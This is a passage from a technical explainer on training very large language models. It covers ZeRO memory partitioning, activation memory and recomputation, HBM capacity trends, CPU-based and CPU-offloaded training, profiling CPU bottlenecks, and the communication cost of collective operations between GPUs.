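The table shows what this saves in the example.

| GB per GPU | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 12.7 | 12.7 | 75.9 | 101.3 |
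| Stage 1 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.6 | 25.9 |
| Stage 2 | 12.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 13.3 |
| Stage 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8, plus the layers in use |

Stage 1 already saves three quarters of the memory and sends no more data over the network than plain data parallelism. Stage 3 sends about 1.5 times as much, though the GPU can fetch the next layer's weights while it computes the current one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a compromise in which Meta divided all three items but kept the fetched weights after the forward pass, which avoided fetching them again for the backward pass.

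The savings depend on the number of GPUs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, where even stage 3 leaves 140 GB on each.

With 8,192 GPUs, stage 3 could hold the example model without any other splitting. Each GPU would store 0.8 GB permanently and 6.4 GB for each layer it was using. But a batch of 16 million tokens contains only about 1,950 texts of 8,192 tokens, so most GPUs would have no text of their own to process. ZeRO also doesn't reduce the memory needed for activations, which differ between copies of the model because each copy processes different text.

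### Activation memory

Memory use rises during the forward pass as the GPU stores activations, then falls during the backward pass as the GPU frees them layer by layer.

For models built like Llama, Fujii and colleagues give the activation memory of one layer, in bytes, as:

s × b × h × (12 + 4k/a + 8f/h)

Here s is the number of tokens in a text, b is the number of texts processed together, h is the width of the model, and f is the width inside the block that processes each token separately. Attention has a parallel heads, which share k sets of keys and values, the numbers that attention compares other tokens with and passes on to them. Llama 3.1 405B has h = 16,384, f = 53,248, a = 128 and k = 8, so the bracket comes to 38.25. One text of 8,192 tokens therefore needs 5.1 GB per layer, or 647 GB for all 126 layers, which is 80% of the size of the weights.

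Each of the example's 128 copies processes about 15 such texts per step. Storing the activations for all of them at once would take almost 10 TB, so the software splits them into micro-batches of one text each. It runs the forward and backward passes on one micro-batch at a time, adds up the gradients, and updates the weights once at the end. Activation memory then grows with the size of the micro-batch rather than the full batch.

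It also grows in proportion to the length of the text, but only because the FlashAttention routine computes attention in small tiles and never stores the full table of comparisons between tokens. In the example, that table would take 17 GB per layer in BF16, more than three times as much as everything else in the layer, and it would quadruple whenever the text doubled in length. Even with FlashAttention, a text of 131,072 tokens would need 10 TB. When Meta trained on texts of this length, it split each one across 16 GPUs.

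How much of the 647 GB each GPU must hold depends on how the model is split. Suppose the 64 GPUs that share a copy of the model form eight pipeline stages, each with an eighth of the layers, and the eight GPUs in a stage share every matrix. Sharing the matrices can divide the activation memory per GPU by eight. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) explains why the pipeline doesn't reduce it further on the first stage. To stay busy, the first stage starts new micro-batches while earlier ones are still in later stages. It therefore holds activations from eight micro-batches for an eighth of the layers, which take as much memory as those from one micro-batch for all the layers. Each GPU in the first stage then needs 81 GB for activations.

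With ZeRO stage 1, the total is 107 GB out of the GB200's 186 GB. Without ZeRO, it would be 182 GB, which is still below capacity, but the run would probably fail because the total leaves out temporary buffers and wasted space. In 454 experiments, Fujii and colleagues never ran out of memory when their estimate was below 80% of the GPU's capacity, which is 149 GB for a GB200.

The formula can overestimate how much memory careful software needs. It gives the same 81 GB for the first stage of Meta's layout, but Meta trained on texts of 8,192 tokens using H100s with only 80 GB, without the recomputation described below. Its engineers profiled memory use, freed data as soon as no later calculation needed it, and gave the first stage one layer fewer.

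### Recomputing activations

In full recomputation, a GPU keeps only the input to each layer and repeats that layer's forward pass just before its backward pass. This cuts the stored activations from 38.25 to 2 bytes per token and unit of width. On the example's first pipeline stage, they fall from 81 GB to 34 GB, or to about 4 GB if the eight GPUs divide the saved inputs and gather them when needed.

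Recomputing activations increases the arithmetic by a third. If the GPUs kept doing arithmetic at the same rate, the example's step would take 6.3 seconds instead of 4.75, the run would take 72 days instead of 54, and MFU would fall from 40% to 30%. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a similar slowdown of 30–40% more time in NVIDIA's own training runs.

"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" found that most recomputation of activations was unnecessary. The attention comparisons took up much of the memory but needed little arithmetic, so recomputing only those saved 70% of the activation memory in GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, for 2.7% more FLOP. Combined with a more even division of the remaining activations among GPUs, this raised MFU from 42.1% with full recomputation to 54.2% on a 530-billion-parameter model running on 2,240 A100 GPUs.

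FlashAttention now recomputes the attention comparisons automatically, so the example's 81 GB already includes this saving. Any further recomputation has to repeat operations that take more computation. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports that the best MFU for a 30-billion-parameter Llama model was 51.4% without recomputing layers and 40.4% with every layer recomputed. The faster run also used a better normalisation routine and a different split, so recomputation may not explain the whole gap.

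### How HBM is built

An HBM stack consists of several memory dies on top of a base die with control circuits, all connected by vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits right beside the processor, usually on a silicon interposer, a layer with wiring fine enough for thousands of connections. Each connection is fairly slow, but together they provide high bandwidth, and they use little energy because they are short.

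In the HBM4 standard, published in April 2025 by the industry body JEDEC, each stack has 2,048 data lines running at up to 8 Gbit/s, which gives 2 TB/s. A stack can have up to 16 dies and hold 64 GB. Rubin uses eight stacks of 36 GB and runs them faster than the standard, at 2.4 TB/s each. The edges of a processor have limited room for stacks, so capacity has to grow mainly through taller stacks and denser dies.

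AMD's Fiji, a graphics chip from 2015, was the first processor with HBM. The table compares it with later accelerators. Peak speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic, except Fiji's, which is for 32-bit.

| Chip | HBM | Bandwidth | Peak, PFLOP/s | HBM per PFLOP/s | FLOP per byte moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Fiji | 4 GB | 0.5 TB/s | 0.0086 | 465 GB | 17 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 0.31 | 256 GB | 153 |
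| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.99 | 81 GB | 296 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 2.5 | 74 GB | 312 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 4 | 72 GB | 208 |

From the A100 to Rubin, peak speed rose 13-fold, memory bandwidth 9-fold and memory capacity only 3.6-fold. Bandwidth has recently caught up somewhat with peak speed, at least in BF16.

Dense models don't need memory capacity to grow as fast as computation, because the best model size grows more slowly. In Meta's scaling experiments, the best number of training tokens grew as the 0.53 power of the total FLOP, so the best number of parameters grew as the 0.47 power. With 13 times the computation, the best model is only about 3.3 times as large, so capacity has roughly kept up. It has not kept up for teams that use Rubin's 4-bit speed, which is 112 times the A100's BF16 speed, because the best model would then be nine times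 as large. MoE models also need more memory for the same arithmetic, because they have to store inactive experts.

Capacity may now stop growing for a while. The next version of the memory, HBM4E, fits 48 GB into a stack of 12 dies and delivers 4 TB/s (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*), and customers already have samples (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers*). But NVIDIA is reportedly moving Rubin's successor from 12-die stacks to 8-die stacks (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). With the same dies, an 8-die stack would hold 32 GB, though it could keep its full bandwidth because the bus would be just as wide.

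Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* mentions test designs with as little as 192 GB of memory, a third less than Rubin has. In *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, Li (2026) expects that smaller memories could make developers reconsider how many GPUs a large model needs. At 192 GB, the example's memory budget would be almost the same as on a GB200.

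### What more memory buys

*How To Scale Your Model* argues that memory capacity rarely limits pretraining on very large numbers of chips, because recomputation can make almost any model fit. That is true if the question is whether a run is possible, but the methods that make it fit also slow it down, and more memory lets planners use them less.

Fujii and colleagues generally trained fastest when they split the model as little as memory allowed. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, they reached 443 TFLOP/s per GPU when two GPUs shared each matrix, and 406 when four did. With smaller pieces of a matrix, each GPU does less arithmetic per byte it moves, and the GPUs have to exchange more results. Sharing each matrix between two GPUs also left enough memory for a micro-batch of two texts, processed at once, which raised the speed to 479 TFLOP/s. The spread was wider on 256 A100s,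 where a 16-way split reached 106 TFLOP/s and a 4-way split with a larger micro-batch reached 197.

In the example, sharing each matrix among four GPUs instead of eight would raise the memory needed by each GPU in the first pipeline stage to 213 GB. That is too much for a GB200 but fits within 80% of the 288 GB on a GB300 or Rubin. Each GPU would work on matrix pieces twice as large. But the machine would hold 256 copies of the model instead of 128, and with only about eight texts per copy, the pipeline would be partly empty for more of each step.

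### When memory runs out

The clearest sign of a memory problem is an out-of-memory error, which stops the run when the GPU cannot supply a block of memory the program requests. The error may occur only in the first pipeline stage, while GPUs in later stages have plenty of free memory. It may also appear only after the first step, because the software often creates Adam's averages at the first update. A memory test should therefore run for several steps.

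Sometimes a run hits an out-of-memory error even though much of the memory is free. The program stores short-lived results among activations it has to keep, and deleting those results leaves gaps too small for the next large request. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail from this fragmentation with more than 30% of memory still free. Temporary buffers can also use up memory. Some software copies all the gradients into one FP32 buffer before summing them, and in the example that buffer would take 25 GB per GPU.

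A run that fits in memory can still have a memory problem if it depends on heavy recomputation. This lowers MFU but produces no error message. Engineers can detect it by also calculating hardware FLOP utilisation, which counts the repeated arithmetic. If that figure is a third higher than MFU, the GPUs are repeating the entire forward pass.

It makes sense to try the cheapest remedies first:

1. Remove waste by freeing data early, reserving large blocks in advance and limiting the size of buffers. Newer software may help. *TorchTitan* (2024) reports that PyTorch's rewritten FSDP uses 7% less memory on a 7-billion-parameter model.
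2. Divide the optimiser state with ZeRO stage 1, which adds no network traffic.
3. Reduce the micro-batch, down to a single text if necessary. The matrix multiplications become somewhat less efficient.
4. Recompute operations that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic, and only on the GPUs that are short of memory.
5. Divide the gradients and weights too, if the network can carry the extra traffic.
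6. Split the model over more GPUs, or divide each text if long texts are the cause.
7. Recompute whole layers, but only as many as necessary.

The order of the last two may be reversed on some machines. In Fujii and colleagues' H100 test, sharing each matrix among twice as many GPUs slowed training by about 8%, much less than full recomputation did, but the slowdown would be far greater if the GPUs had to exchange results over the slower scale-out network. Two other options are using an optimiser that keeps fewer numbers per parameter and moving part of the optimiser state to the CPU's memory.

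## Using CPUs, as trainers and as helpers

Until about 2013, researchers trained the largest neural networks on CPUs alone. GPUs now do the arithmetic, but every GPU server still contains CPUs, which send the GPUs work and can provide them with extra memory.

### Training without locks

Training steps have to follow one another, so when several CPU cores share one set of weights, a lock is the obvious way to keep the steps in order. One core reserves the weights, changes them and releases them while the other cores wait. In many models of the time, gradients were so quick to compute that the cores mostly waited for locks.

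*HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011) removed the locks. Each core picks a random training example, reads the weights that example uses, computes the gradient and adds the change to each weight. The hardware guarantees that each addition to a single weight finishes without interruption. But other cores may change the weights after a core reads them and before it writes its update, so many gradients are slightly out of date.

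This does little harm if the updates are sparse, meaning that each example changes only a few weights. Niu and colleagues proved this for losses shaped like a bowl, with a single minimum. Compared with updates that are never out of date, the number needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows by a factor of

1 + 6τρ + 6τ²Ω√Δ

- τ is the largest number of updates that other cores make between one core's reading and writing. It is roughly proportional to the number of cores.
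- Ω is the largest number of weights that any example uses.
- Δ is the share of examples that use the most common weight.
- ρ is the largest share of examples that overlap with any one example.

Suppose τ is 10, each example uses 10 weights, and each weight appears in at most one in a billion examples. The factor is then about 1.2, so ten cores finish more than eight times as fast as one.

In tests on ten cores, Hogwild! sped up a text classifier threefold, image segmentation more than fourfold and a name-matching task ninefold. On a Netflix film-rating dataset, Hogwild! took 301 seconds, while a scheme in which the cores wrote in turn took 2,569. The text classifier did not meet the sparsity condition, since at least one of its weights appeared in every example, so the method can work somewhat outside the cases its guarantee covers.

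A dense transformer doesn't meet the condition. Every token passes through every weight matrix, so a single text produces a non-zero gradient for almost every weight. The main exception is the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers, which holds about 2 billion of the example model's 405 billion parameters. With Ω at 405 billion and both Δ and ρ at 1, the factor for τ = 10 is about 240 trillion. That makes the guarantee useless here, though it doesn't prove that lock-free training would fail. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse for a single token, but a batch of millions of tokens reaches nearly every expert.

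### DistBelief and the GPU servers that matched it

In 2012, Dean, Corrado and colleagues described Google's DistBelief system in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. It trained neural networks on clusters with thousands of machines and tens of thousands of CPU cores. A set of machines called parameter servers held the weights, each storing one part. Other machines held copies of the model, often with each copy split over several machines, and trained them with a method called Downpour SGD:

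1. A copy fetches the current weights from the parameter servers.
2. It computes a gradient on a small batch from its own share of the data.
3. It sends the gradient to the parameter servers, which apply it immediately without waiting for the other copies.

If a machine failed, only its own copy stopped. The drawback was again out-of-date gradients. This time the networks were dense and their loss had many minima, and no theory showed that the method was safe for them. The method worked well in practice once the engineers gave each weight its own learning rate and started with a single copy before adding the rest.

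The largest network had 1.7 billion parameters and sorted images into 21,000 categories. Its accuracy was over 15%, a relative improvement of more than 60% on the best earlier result. One copy split over 81 machines ran more than 12 times as fast as on a single machine. A speech model with 42 million parameters ran only 2.2 times as fast on eight machines as on one, and slowed down with more, because sending data between machines took more time than splitting the arithmetic saved.

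DistBelief also trained the speech model to a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a single GPU needed, but it used a large cluster to do so. A year later, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) used three servers with four consumer GPUs each to train networks of over a billion parameters in a couple of days. DistBelief had needed 1,000 machines and 16,000 cores for similar work. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's hardware at around $1 million and the cost of the GPU system at a small fraction of that. With 16 servers, Coates and colleagues trained a network of 11 billion parameters.

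The GPUs needed a fast network to do this. Coates and colleagues calculated that a GPU could compute a gradient for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but copying it to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. They used InfiniBand, a much faster network used in supercomputers, and had all the GPUs work on the same batch. Large runs have mostly stayed synchronous since then, though asynchronous updates have returned for training over slow links between sites.

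### How far behind CPUs are now

The table compares two server CPUs with a GB200 GPU. The figures for Grace, NVIDIA's CPU, come from *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025), and those for the LX2, a Chinese CPU, from *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026).

| | Grace CPU | LX2 CPU | GB200 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72 | 304 | 148 |
| Peak arithmetic | 3 TFLOP/s | 241 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | 2,500 TFLOP/s (BF16) |
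| HBM | none | 32 GB at 4 TB/s | 186 GB at 8 TB/s |
| Ordinary memory | 480 GB at 0.5 TB/s | 256 GB | none of its own |

Grace does its arithmetic in ordinary vector units, which multiply short lists of numbers. The LX2 is about 80 times as fast because each core also has a matrix unit, which it controls through SME, an extension of the Arm instruction set. Intel's equivalent, AMX, can do 1,024 BF16 operations per core per clock cycle, so a 128-core Xeon at 2 GHz would peak at about 260 TFLOP/s. A CPU with matrix units is therefore about ten times slower than a GB200, and one without them is hundreds of times slower.

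For a small model, the lower speed of CPUs may not matter. Training 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 40% of peak, a GB200 would need 20 minutes, an LX2 three and a half hours and a Grace almost 12 days. CPUs are also still a sensible choice for sparse models that suit Hogwild!, and for scientific work that alternates between simulation and training on the same machine.

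The other reason to train on CPUs is a shortage of GPUs. Tom's Hardware attributes China's recent CPU-only supercomputers largely to US limits on GPU exports. The biggest is LineShine in Shenzhen, with about 45,000 LX2s. It took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2026 and kept it in November (Ma, 2026, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*).

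That list ranks machines by 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't need. In 16-bit arithmetic, LineShine peaks at 11 EFLOP/s, about half the peak of the 8,192 GPUs in the example run. At 40% MFU, that run would take about 100 days on the whole of LineShine, compared with 54 on the GPUs. LineShine draws around 42 MW at full load. The 40% may be optimistic, because Dongarra reports that figure as an achievement even for individual matrix routines.

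LineShine's designers argue that putting the matrix units in the CPU avoids slow transfers between CPU and GPU. But the processor still needs a separate engine to move data between its 32 GB of fast memory and its other 256 GB, which is slower.

Scientists have trained large models on LineShine. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes models that predict the forces between atoms, which ran on both LineShine and a GPU supercomputer. But there seems to be no public example from 2025 or 2026 of a frontier-scale language model trained on CPUs alone. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) lists running large models among the machine's uses, but not training them.

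### What the CPU does in a GPU run

In an ordinary GPU run, the CPU has four main jobs.

**Loading data.** The CPU reads the training data, arranges it into batches and copies them to the GPUs. Text is easy to load because the example's batch of 16 million tokens, at four bytes each, is only 64 MB for the whole machine every 4.75 seconds. Images and video are harder because the CPU often has to decompress them first. Storage can still cause trouble for text models. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) lists it among the problems engineers had to solve when training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model on a Swiss supercomputer.

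**Launching work.** A GPU runs a sequence of small programs called kernels, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalisation. The CPU puts each kernel in a queue, which takes a few microseconds. The CPU normally stays well ahead of the GPU, so the GPU always has another kernel ready.

**Saving checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, used to restart a run after a failure. The example's FP32 weights and Adam averages take 4.9 TB, or 0.6 GB per GPU. Each GPU can copy its share to CPU memory in milliseconds, then resume training while the CPU writes the copy to storage.

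If the optimiser state does not fit in HBM, the CPU can store it and compute the optimiser updates, which is called offloading. In reinforcement learning, CPUs also run the tools and code environments that the model uses.

### Moving the optimiser to the CPU

*ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) worked out which parts of a training step to give to the CPU. The forward and backward passes have to stay on the GPU because they contain nearly all the arithmetic, but the Adam update can move. The FP32 numbers should move with it, or they would have to cross the link between the GPU and CPU at every step.

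The GPU then keeps only the 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. A step runs as follows:

1. The GPU does the forward pass.
2. During the backward pass, it sends each group of gradients to the CPU as soon as they are ready, at 2 bytes per parameter.
3. The CPU runs Adam on the FP32 weights.
4. The CPU sends the new 16-bit weights back, at another 2 bytes per parameter.

Ren and colleagues showed that 4 bytes per parameter is the least traffic possible if each item moves as a whole. On one V100 GPU with 32 GB, offloading raised the size of the largest trainable model from 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. A 10-billion-parameter model ran at 40 TFLOP/s with offloading, compared with 30 TFLOP/s for the 1.4-billion-parameter model without it.

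Newer hardware has moved the bottleneck from the link between CPU and GPU to the CPU itself. The V100 was connected to its CPU by PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, at about 16 GB/s each way. NVIDIA's GH200 joins a Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU with a link of 450 GB/s each way. But its GPU is 330 times as fast as its CPU, compared with about 60 times in the V100 server. When Lian and colleagues ran ZeRO-Offload on a GH200, the GPU was idle for 40–50% of each step.

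The times for a 5-billion-parameter model show why. The Adam time is estimated by interpolating between the measurements for 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the transfer times assume the link runs at full speed.

| Operation | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients to the CPU, in FP32 | 20 GB | 0.04 s |
| Adam on the CPU | about 140 GB read and written in CPU memory | 0.39 s |
| New weights to the GPU, in FP32 | 20 GB | 0.04 s |

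The update takes almost ten times as long as either transfer, and its speed depends largely on CPU memory bandwidth. Moving 140 GB at Grace's peak of 500 GB/s would take 0.28 seconds even if the arithmetic took no time.

SuperOffload, the system that Lian and colleagues built, hides most of this time. It makes four changes, and the throughput of the 5-billion-parameter model rose with each one:

| Change | TFLOP/s |
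|---|---|
| Starting point, similar to ZeRO-Offload | 116 |
| Adam code written for Grace | 128 |
| Convert number formats on the GPU and send FP32 | 144 |
| Start updating before all gradients have arrived | 209 |
| Update the last few groups of weights on the GPU | 239 |

Sending FP32 doubles the traffic, but the link is so fast that converting the numbers on the CPU would take longer than sending the extra data. The biggest gain came from starting the updates early. Before updating any weights, training software usually waits for the complete gradient, checks it for invalid numbers and shrinks it if it is too large. SuperOffload instead updates each group of weights as its gradients arrive, and undoes the update if the complete gradient turns out to be invalid or too large. In a test with a 175-billion-parameter model, it undid updates often in the first 1,000 steps but only 93 times in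 the next 79,000.

Even 239 TFLOP/s is only 24% of the GPU's peak. The batch had just eight texts, so the CPU had to update every weight after very little GPU work. With larger batches, offloading slows training much less.

Suppose a team wants to continue training the 405-billion-parameter model on 32 GB200 GPUs, with 16 Grace CPUs. Even divided among all the GPUs, the weights, gradients and optimiser state would take 202 GB per GPU, more than the 186 GB available. With offloading, each GPU holds 25 GB of weights and another 25 GB for summing gradients, and each CPU holds about 354 GB. At the speed Lian and colleagues measured, each CPU would need 1.9 seconds to update its 25 billion parameters. With a batch of 1 million tokens, the GPUs would take 76 seconds for the forward and backward passes at 40% MFU, so the update would add less than 3% to that time even if it didn't overlap with the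 passes.

On 8,192 GPUs there is little reason to offload. ZeRO stage 1 has already cut the optimiser state to 0.6 GB per GPU.

Recent systems take offloading further. *MegaTrain* (2026) also keeps the weights in CPU memory and trains models of up to 120 billion parameters on one H200 GPU with 1.5 TB of CPU memory. *OOM* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter MoE model on four H100s, and its system was on average 1.58 times as fast as PyTorch's FSDP with offloading. These systems are useful for adapting a trained model, but they don't provide enough computing power to train one this large from scratch. At 40% MFU, a single H200 would need about 140 years to train 120 billion dense parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens.

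### Finding a CPU bottleneck

A profiler records when the CPU launches each kernel and when the GPU runs it, and draws the two as parallel timelines. When the CPU keeps up, it launches kernels well before the GPU runs them, and the GPU's timeline has almost no gaps. When the CPU is too slow, gaps appear between the GPU kernels, and each kernel starts immediately after its launch. If a launch takes 5 microseconds and the kernel only 2, the GPU is idle 60% of the time. A large matrix multiplication that takes 880 microseconds gives the CPU more than enough time to launch the next kernel.

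The position of the gaps usually points to the cause.

| Gaps in the GPU timeline | Likely cause | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Short gaps between many small kernels | Slow launches | Merge kernels, use larger micro-batches, or record the sequence once and replay it with a single launch (a CUDA graph) |
| A long gap at the start of each step | Late data | Convert text to tokens in advance, add loading processes and prepare several batches ahead |
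| A gap after the CPU reads a result from the GPU | The CPU waited for the result and the queue ran empty | Read the loss less often |
| A gap between the backward pass and the next forward pass | Offloaded updates | Overlap the update with GPU work, or use a larger batch if training allows |
| A long gap at regular intervals of many steps | Checkpoints | Copy to CPU memory and write to storage in the background |

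Engineers can easily confirm that data loading is slow by running a few steps on a made-up batch already in GPU memory. If the gap disappears, data loading was causing it.

*SlideDP* (2026) points out that when several GPUs share a server, offloading can make them compete for PCIe links, CPU memory bandwidth and CPU cores, so offloading may perform better in a test on one GPU than in the full run. The operating system may also put a process on a CPU far from its GPU, which sends every transfer over a slower link. Lian and colleagues prevent this by fixing each process to the cores beside its GPU.

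In a synchronous run, a brief pause on one CPU delays every GPU. Python, for instance, occasionally stops a program to clear unused objects from memory. If thousands of processes do this at different times, the run may lose time at almost every step. Engineers can turn off the automatic clean-up and have all processes clean up at the same step.

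## Working out the communication time between chips

At every training step in the worked example, 128 copies of the model add up their gradients. Each GPU holds 12.7 GB of gradients and sends about twice that amount. Sending the data can take half a second or a few hundredths of a second, depending on which links it crosses.

### The four collectives

In the table, p is the number of chips taking part in the exchange. For the first three collectives, n is the size in bytes of the full set of numbers. For an all-to-all, n is the number of bytes each chip starts with.

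| Collective | Each chip starts with | Each chip ends with | Bytes each chip sends | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-gather | One share of the numbers | All the shares | n(p−1)/p | Fetching weights under ZeRO |
| Reduce-scatter | Its own full set | One share of the sum | n(p−1)/p | Summing gradients under ZeRO |
| All-reduce | Its own full set | The whole sum | 2n(p−1)/p | Summing gradients in plain data parallelism |
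| All-to-all | A different block for every chip | The blocks meant for it | n(p−1)/p | Sending tokens to experts |

An all-reduce takes twice as long as the others because it is a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. An all-to-all sends no more data than an all-gather, but every block has its own destination, so the chips can't combine or copy data along the way.

### How long a ring takes

In the usual cost model, the time for one message is a fixed delay, α, plus the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth, W. *Collective Communication*, a working note that sets out this model, attributes the delay largely to software overhead. The model assumes that messages never compete for a link and that distance doesn't affect the time.

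The simplest efficient all-reduce arranges the chips in a ring. Each chip cuts its numbers into p pieces. In the first round, every chip sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own version of that piece. The chips then pass on the partial sums and keep adding, and after p−1 rounds each chip has the complete sum for one piece. Another p−1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring. Each of the 2(p−1) rounds moves n/p bytes per chip, so the total is:

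time = 2(p−1) × α + 2(p−1)/p × n/W

The bandwidth term changes little with the size of the ring, from 1.5 n/W for four chips to 1.98 n/W for 128. The latency term grows in proportion to the number of chips. The two terms are equal when n = p × α × W.

*Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of about 6 microseconds per hop when NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, runs in its mode for large messages. At that delay, with 128 GPUs at 100 GB/s each, latency and data transfer take equal time for a 77 MB message. For smaller messages, latency takes up most of the time.

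### The gradient exchange in the example

With 12.7 GB of gradients on each GPU, an all-reduce over 128 copies makes each GPU send 25.1 GB.

| Link | Bandwidth per GPU, one way | Time | Share of a 4.75-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 400 Gbit/s network card | 50 GB/s | 0.50 s | 11% |
| 800 Gbit/s of network cards | 100 GB/s | 0.25 s | 5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 0.03 s | 0.6% |

The first row matches the GB200's usual network card. The rest of the example assumes twice that bandwidth, or 100 GB/s. The latency term is only 1.5 milliseconds if the GPUs send all the gradients in one operation.

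The NVLink row is hypothetical, because 128 GPUs don't fit in one rack. In a ring, each GPU sends and receives at the same time, so the 25.1 GB should be divided by the one-way bandwidth of 900 GB/s. Using the 1,800 GB/s that NVIDIA advertises, which counts both directions, would halve the calculated time. Real transfers are also slower than the specification. jianyuh reports that an H100 with a nominal bandwidth of 450 GB/s reached about 370 GB/s for messages of several gigabytes, and only about 150 GB/s for a 58 MB message.

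Much of the exchange can overlap with calculation. Each copy processes about 15 micro-batches per step, and the final gradients appear during the last backward pass, which takes at most 0.2 seconds. At 100 GB/s, the reduce-scatter needs 0.125 seconds and could finish during that pass. At 50 GB/s it needs 0.25 seconds, so the GPUs would have to wait. The all-gather that follows can overlap with the first forward pass of the next step, but that pass lasts only about 0.1 seconds.

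To start the exchange early, the software has to send the gradients in separate groups, called buckets, and each bucket adds the latency again. *The Big Send-off* (Singh, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives 48–80 MB as the usual bucket size in PyTorch's plain data parallelism. The example would need about 253 buckets of 50 MB, each taking 1.0 millisecond for the data and 1.5 for latency. Sent one after another, they would take 0.64 seconds instead of 0.25. Buckets of 1 GB would reduce this to 0.27 seconds, but the first exchange would start later.

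Overlapping communication with computation leaves fewer GPU cores for matrix multiplication. Hu and colleagues explain that NCCL divides each collective into channels and runs each channel on one of the GPU's cores. *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) describes collectives that leave the cores free, which makes training faster in some configurations but not others.

### Trees and hierarchies

A tree has lower latency than a ring. Chips pass partial sums up to a root, which sends the result back down, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of chips. With 24,576 GPUs, a ring takes 49,150 rounds and a binary tree takes about 30.

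In a single binary tree, about half the chips are leaves, with no chips below them, and much of their bandwidth goes unused. NCCL therefore builds two trees, each carrying half the data, and makes the leaves of one tree inner nodes in the other. NVIDIA's *Massively Scale Your Deep Learning Training with NCCL 2.4* reports up to 180 times lower latency than a ring on 24,576 GPUs. *Distributed Deep Neural Network Training* (Jeaugey, NVIDIA, 2019) lists the tree at 95% of full bandwidth and the ring at 100%.

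With those figures, the cost model predicts that the tree is faster below about 1.4 GB in the example and the ring is faster above it. Hu and colleagues measured the same pattern on 16 servers, with trees faster for small messages and rings for large ones, but measurements don't confirm the predicted crossover size. *SpCCL* (2026) found the ring faster at both 50 and 512 MiB on another supercomputer. In *Revisiting the Time Cost Model of AllReduce*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn that the standard model describes all-reduce poorly on modern clusters. The model is good enough for a first estimate, but choosing between the algorithms requires a test on the actual machine.

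Trees also don't help with every collective. Singh and colleagues found that NCCL and its AMD counterpart, RCCL, used only ring algorithms for all-gather and reduce-scatter, the two operations ZeRO depends on. NCCL had a newer algorithm with logarithmic latency, but at the time it supported only one GPU per server.

A hierarchical all-reduce takes advantage of the fast links within each scale-up domain:

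1. The GPUs in each domain do a reduce-scatter, so each one has a share of the domain's sum.
2. Each GPU does an all-reduce of its share with its counterparts in the other domains.
3. The GPUs in each domain do an all-gather to collect the finished shares.

For 8,192 GPUs in 128 domains of 64, this takes 380 rounds instead of 16,382. At 6 microseconds per round, the latency falls from 98 to 2.3 milliseconds. Each GPU also sends only a 64th of the data over the slow network.

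Singh and colleagues built a library around this idea and tested it on 2,048 GPU dies of the Frontier supercomputer. It was up to 168 times as fast as RCCL for reduce-scatter and up to 10 times as fast for all-reduce. Training sped up less, by a factor of up to 4.9 with ZeRO stage 3 and up to 2.4 with plain data parallelism.

Rings suit large messages among a moderate number of chips, trees suit small messages, and hierarchies suit large groups with many chips in each fast domain. The example's gradient exchange would gain little from a hierarchy if each copy of the model occupies 64 GPUs of a single rack, because the 128 GPUs that exchange gradients are then all in different racks and have no fast links between them.

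### Switched racks and tori

In a GB200 or GB300 rack, each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each of the rack's 18 switch chips. Data between any two GPUs passes through a single switch, and each GPU can use its full bandwidth to send to one other GPU or to all of them.

In a torus, data for a distant chip has to use the links of the chips in between. The table compares the rack with Google's TPU 8t. The last row gives ideal figures for 64 chips, which form a 4 × 4 × 4 cube in the TPU's case.

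| | GB200 NVL72 | TPU 8t superpod |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the domain | 72 | 9,600 |
| Direct connections per chip | 18 switches | 6 neighbouring chips |
| Bandwidth per chip, one way | 0.9 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Longest path | One switch | 16 hops for 1,024 chips, more for the full pod |
| All-to-all bandwidth per chip | 0.9 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |

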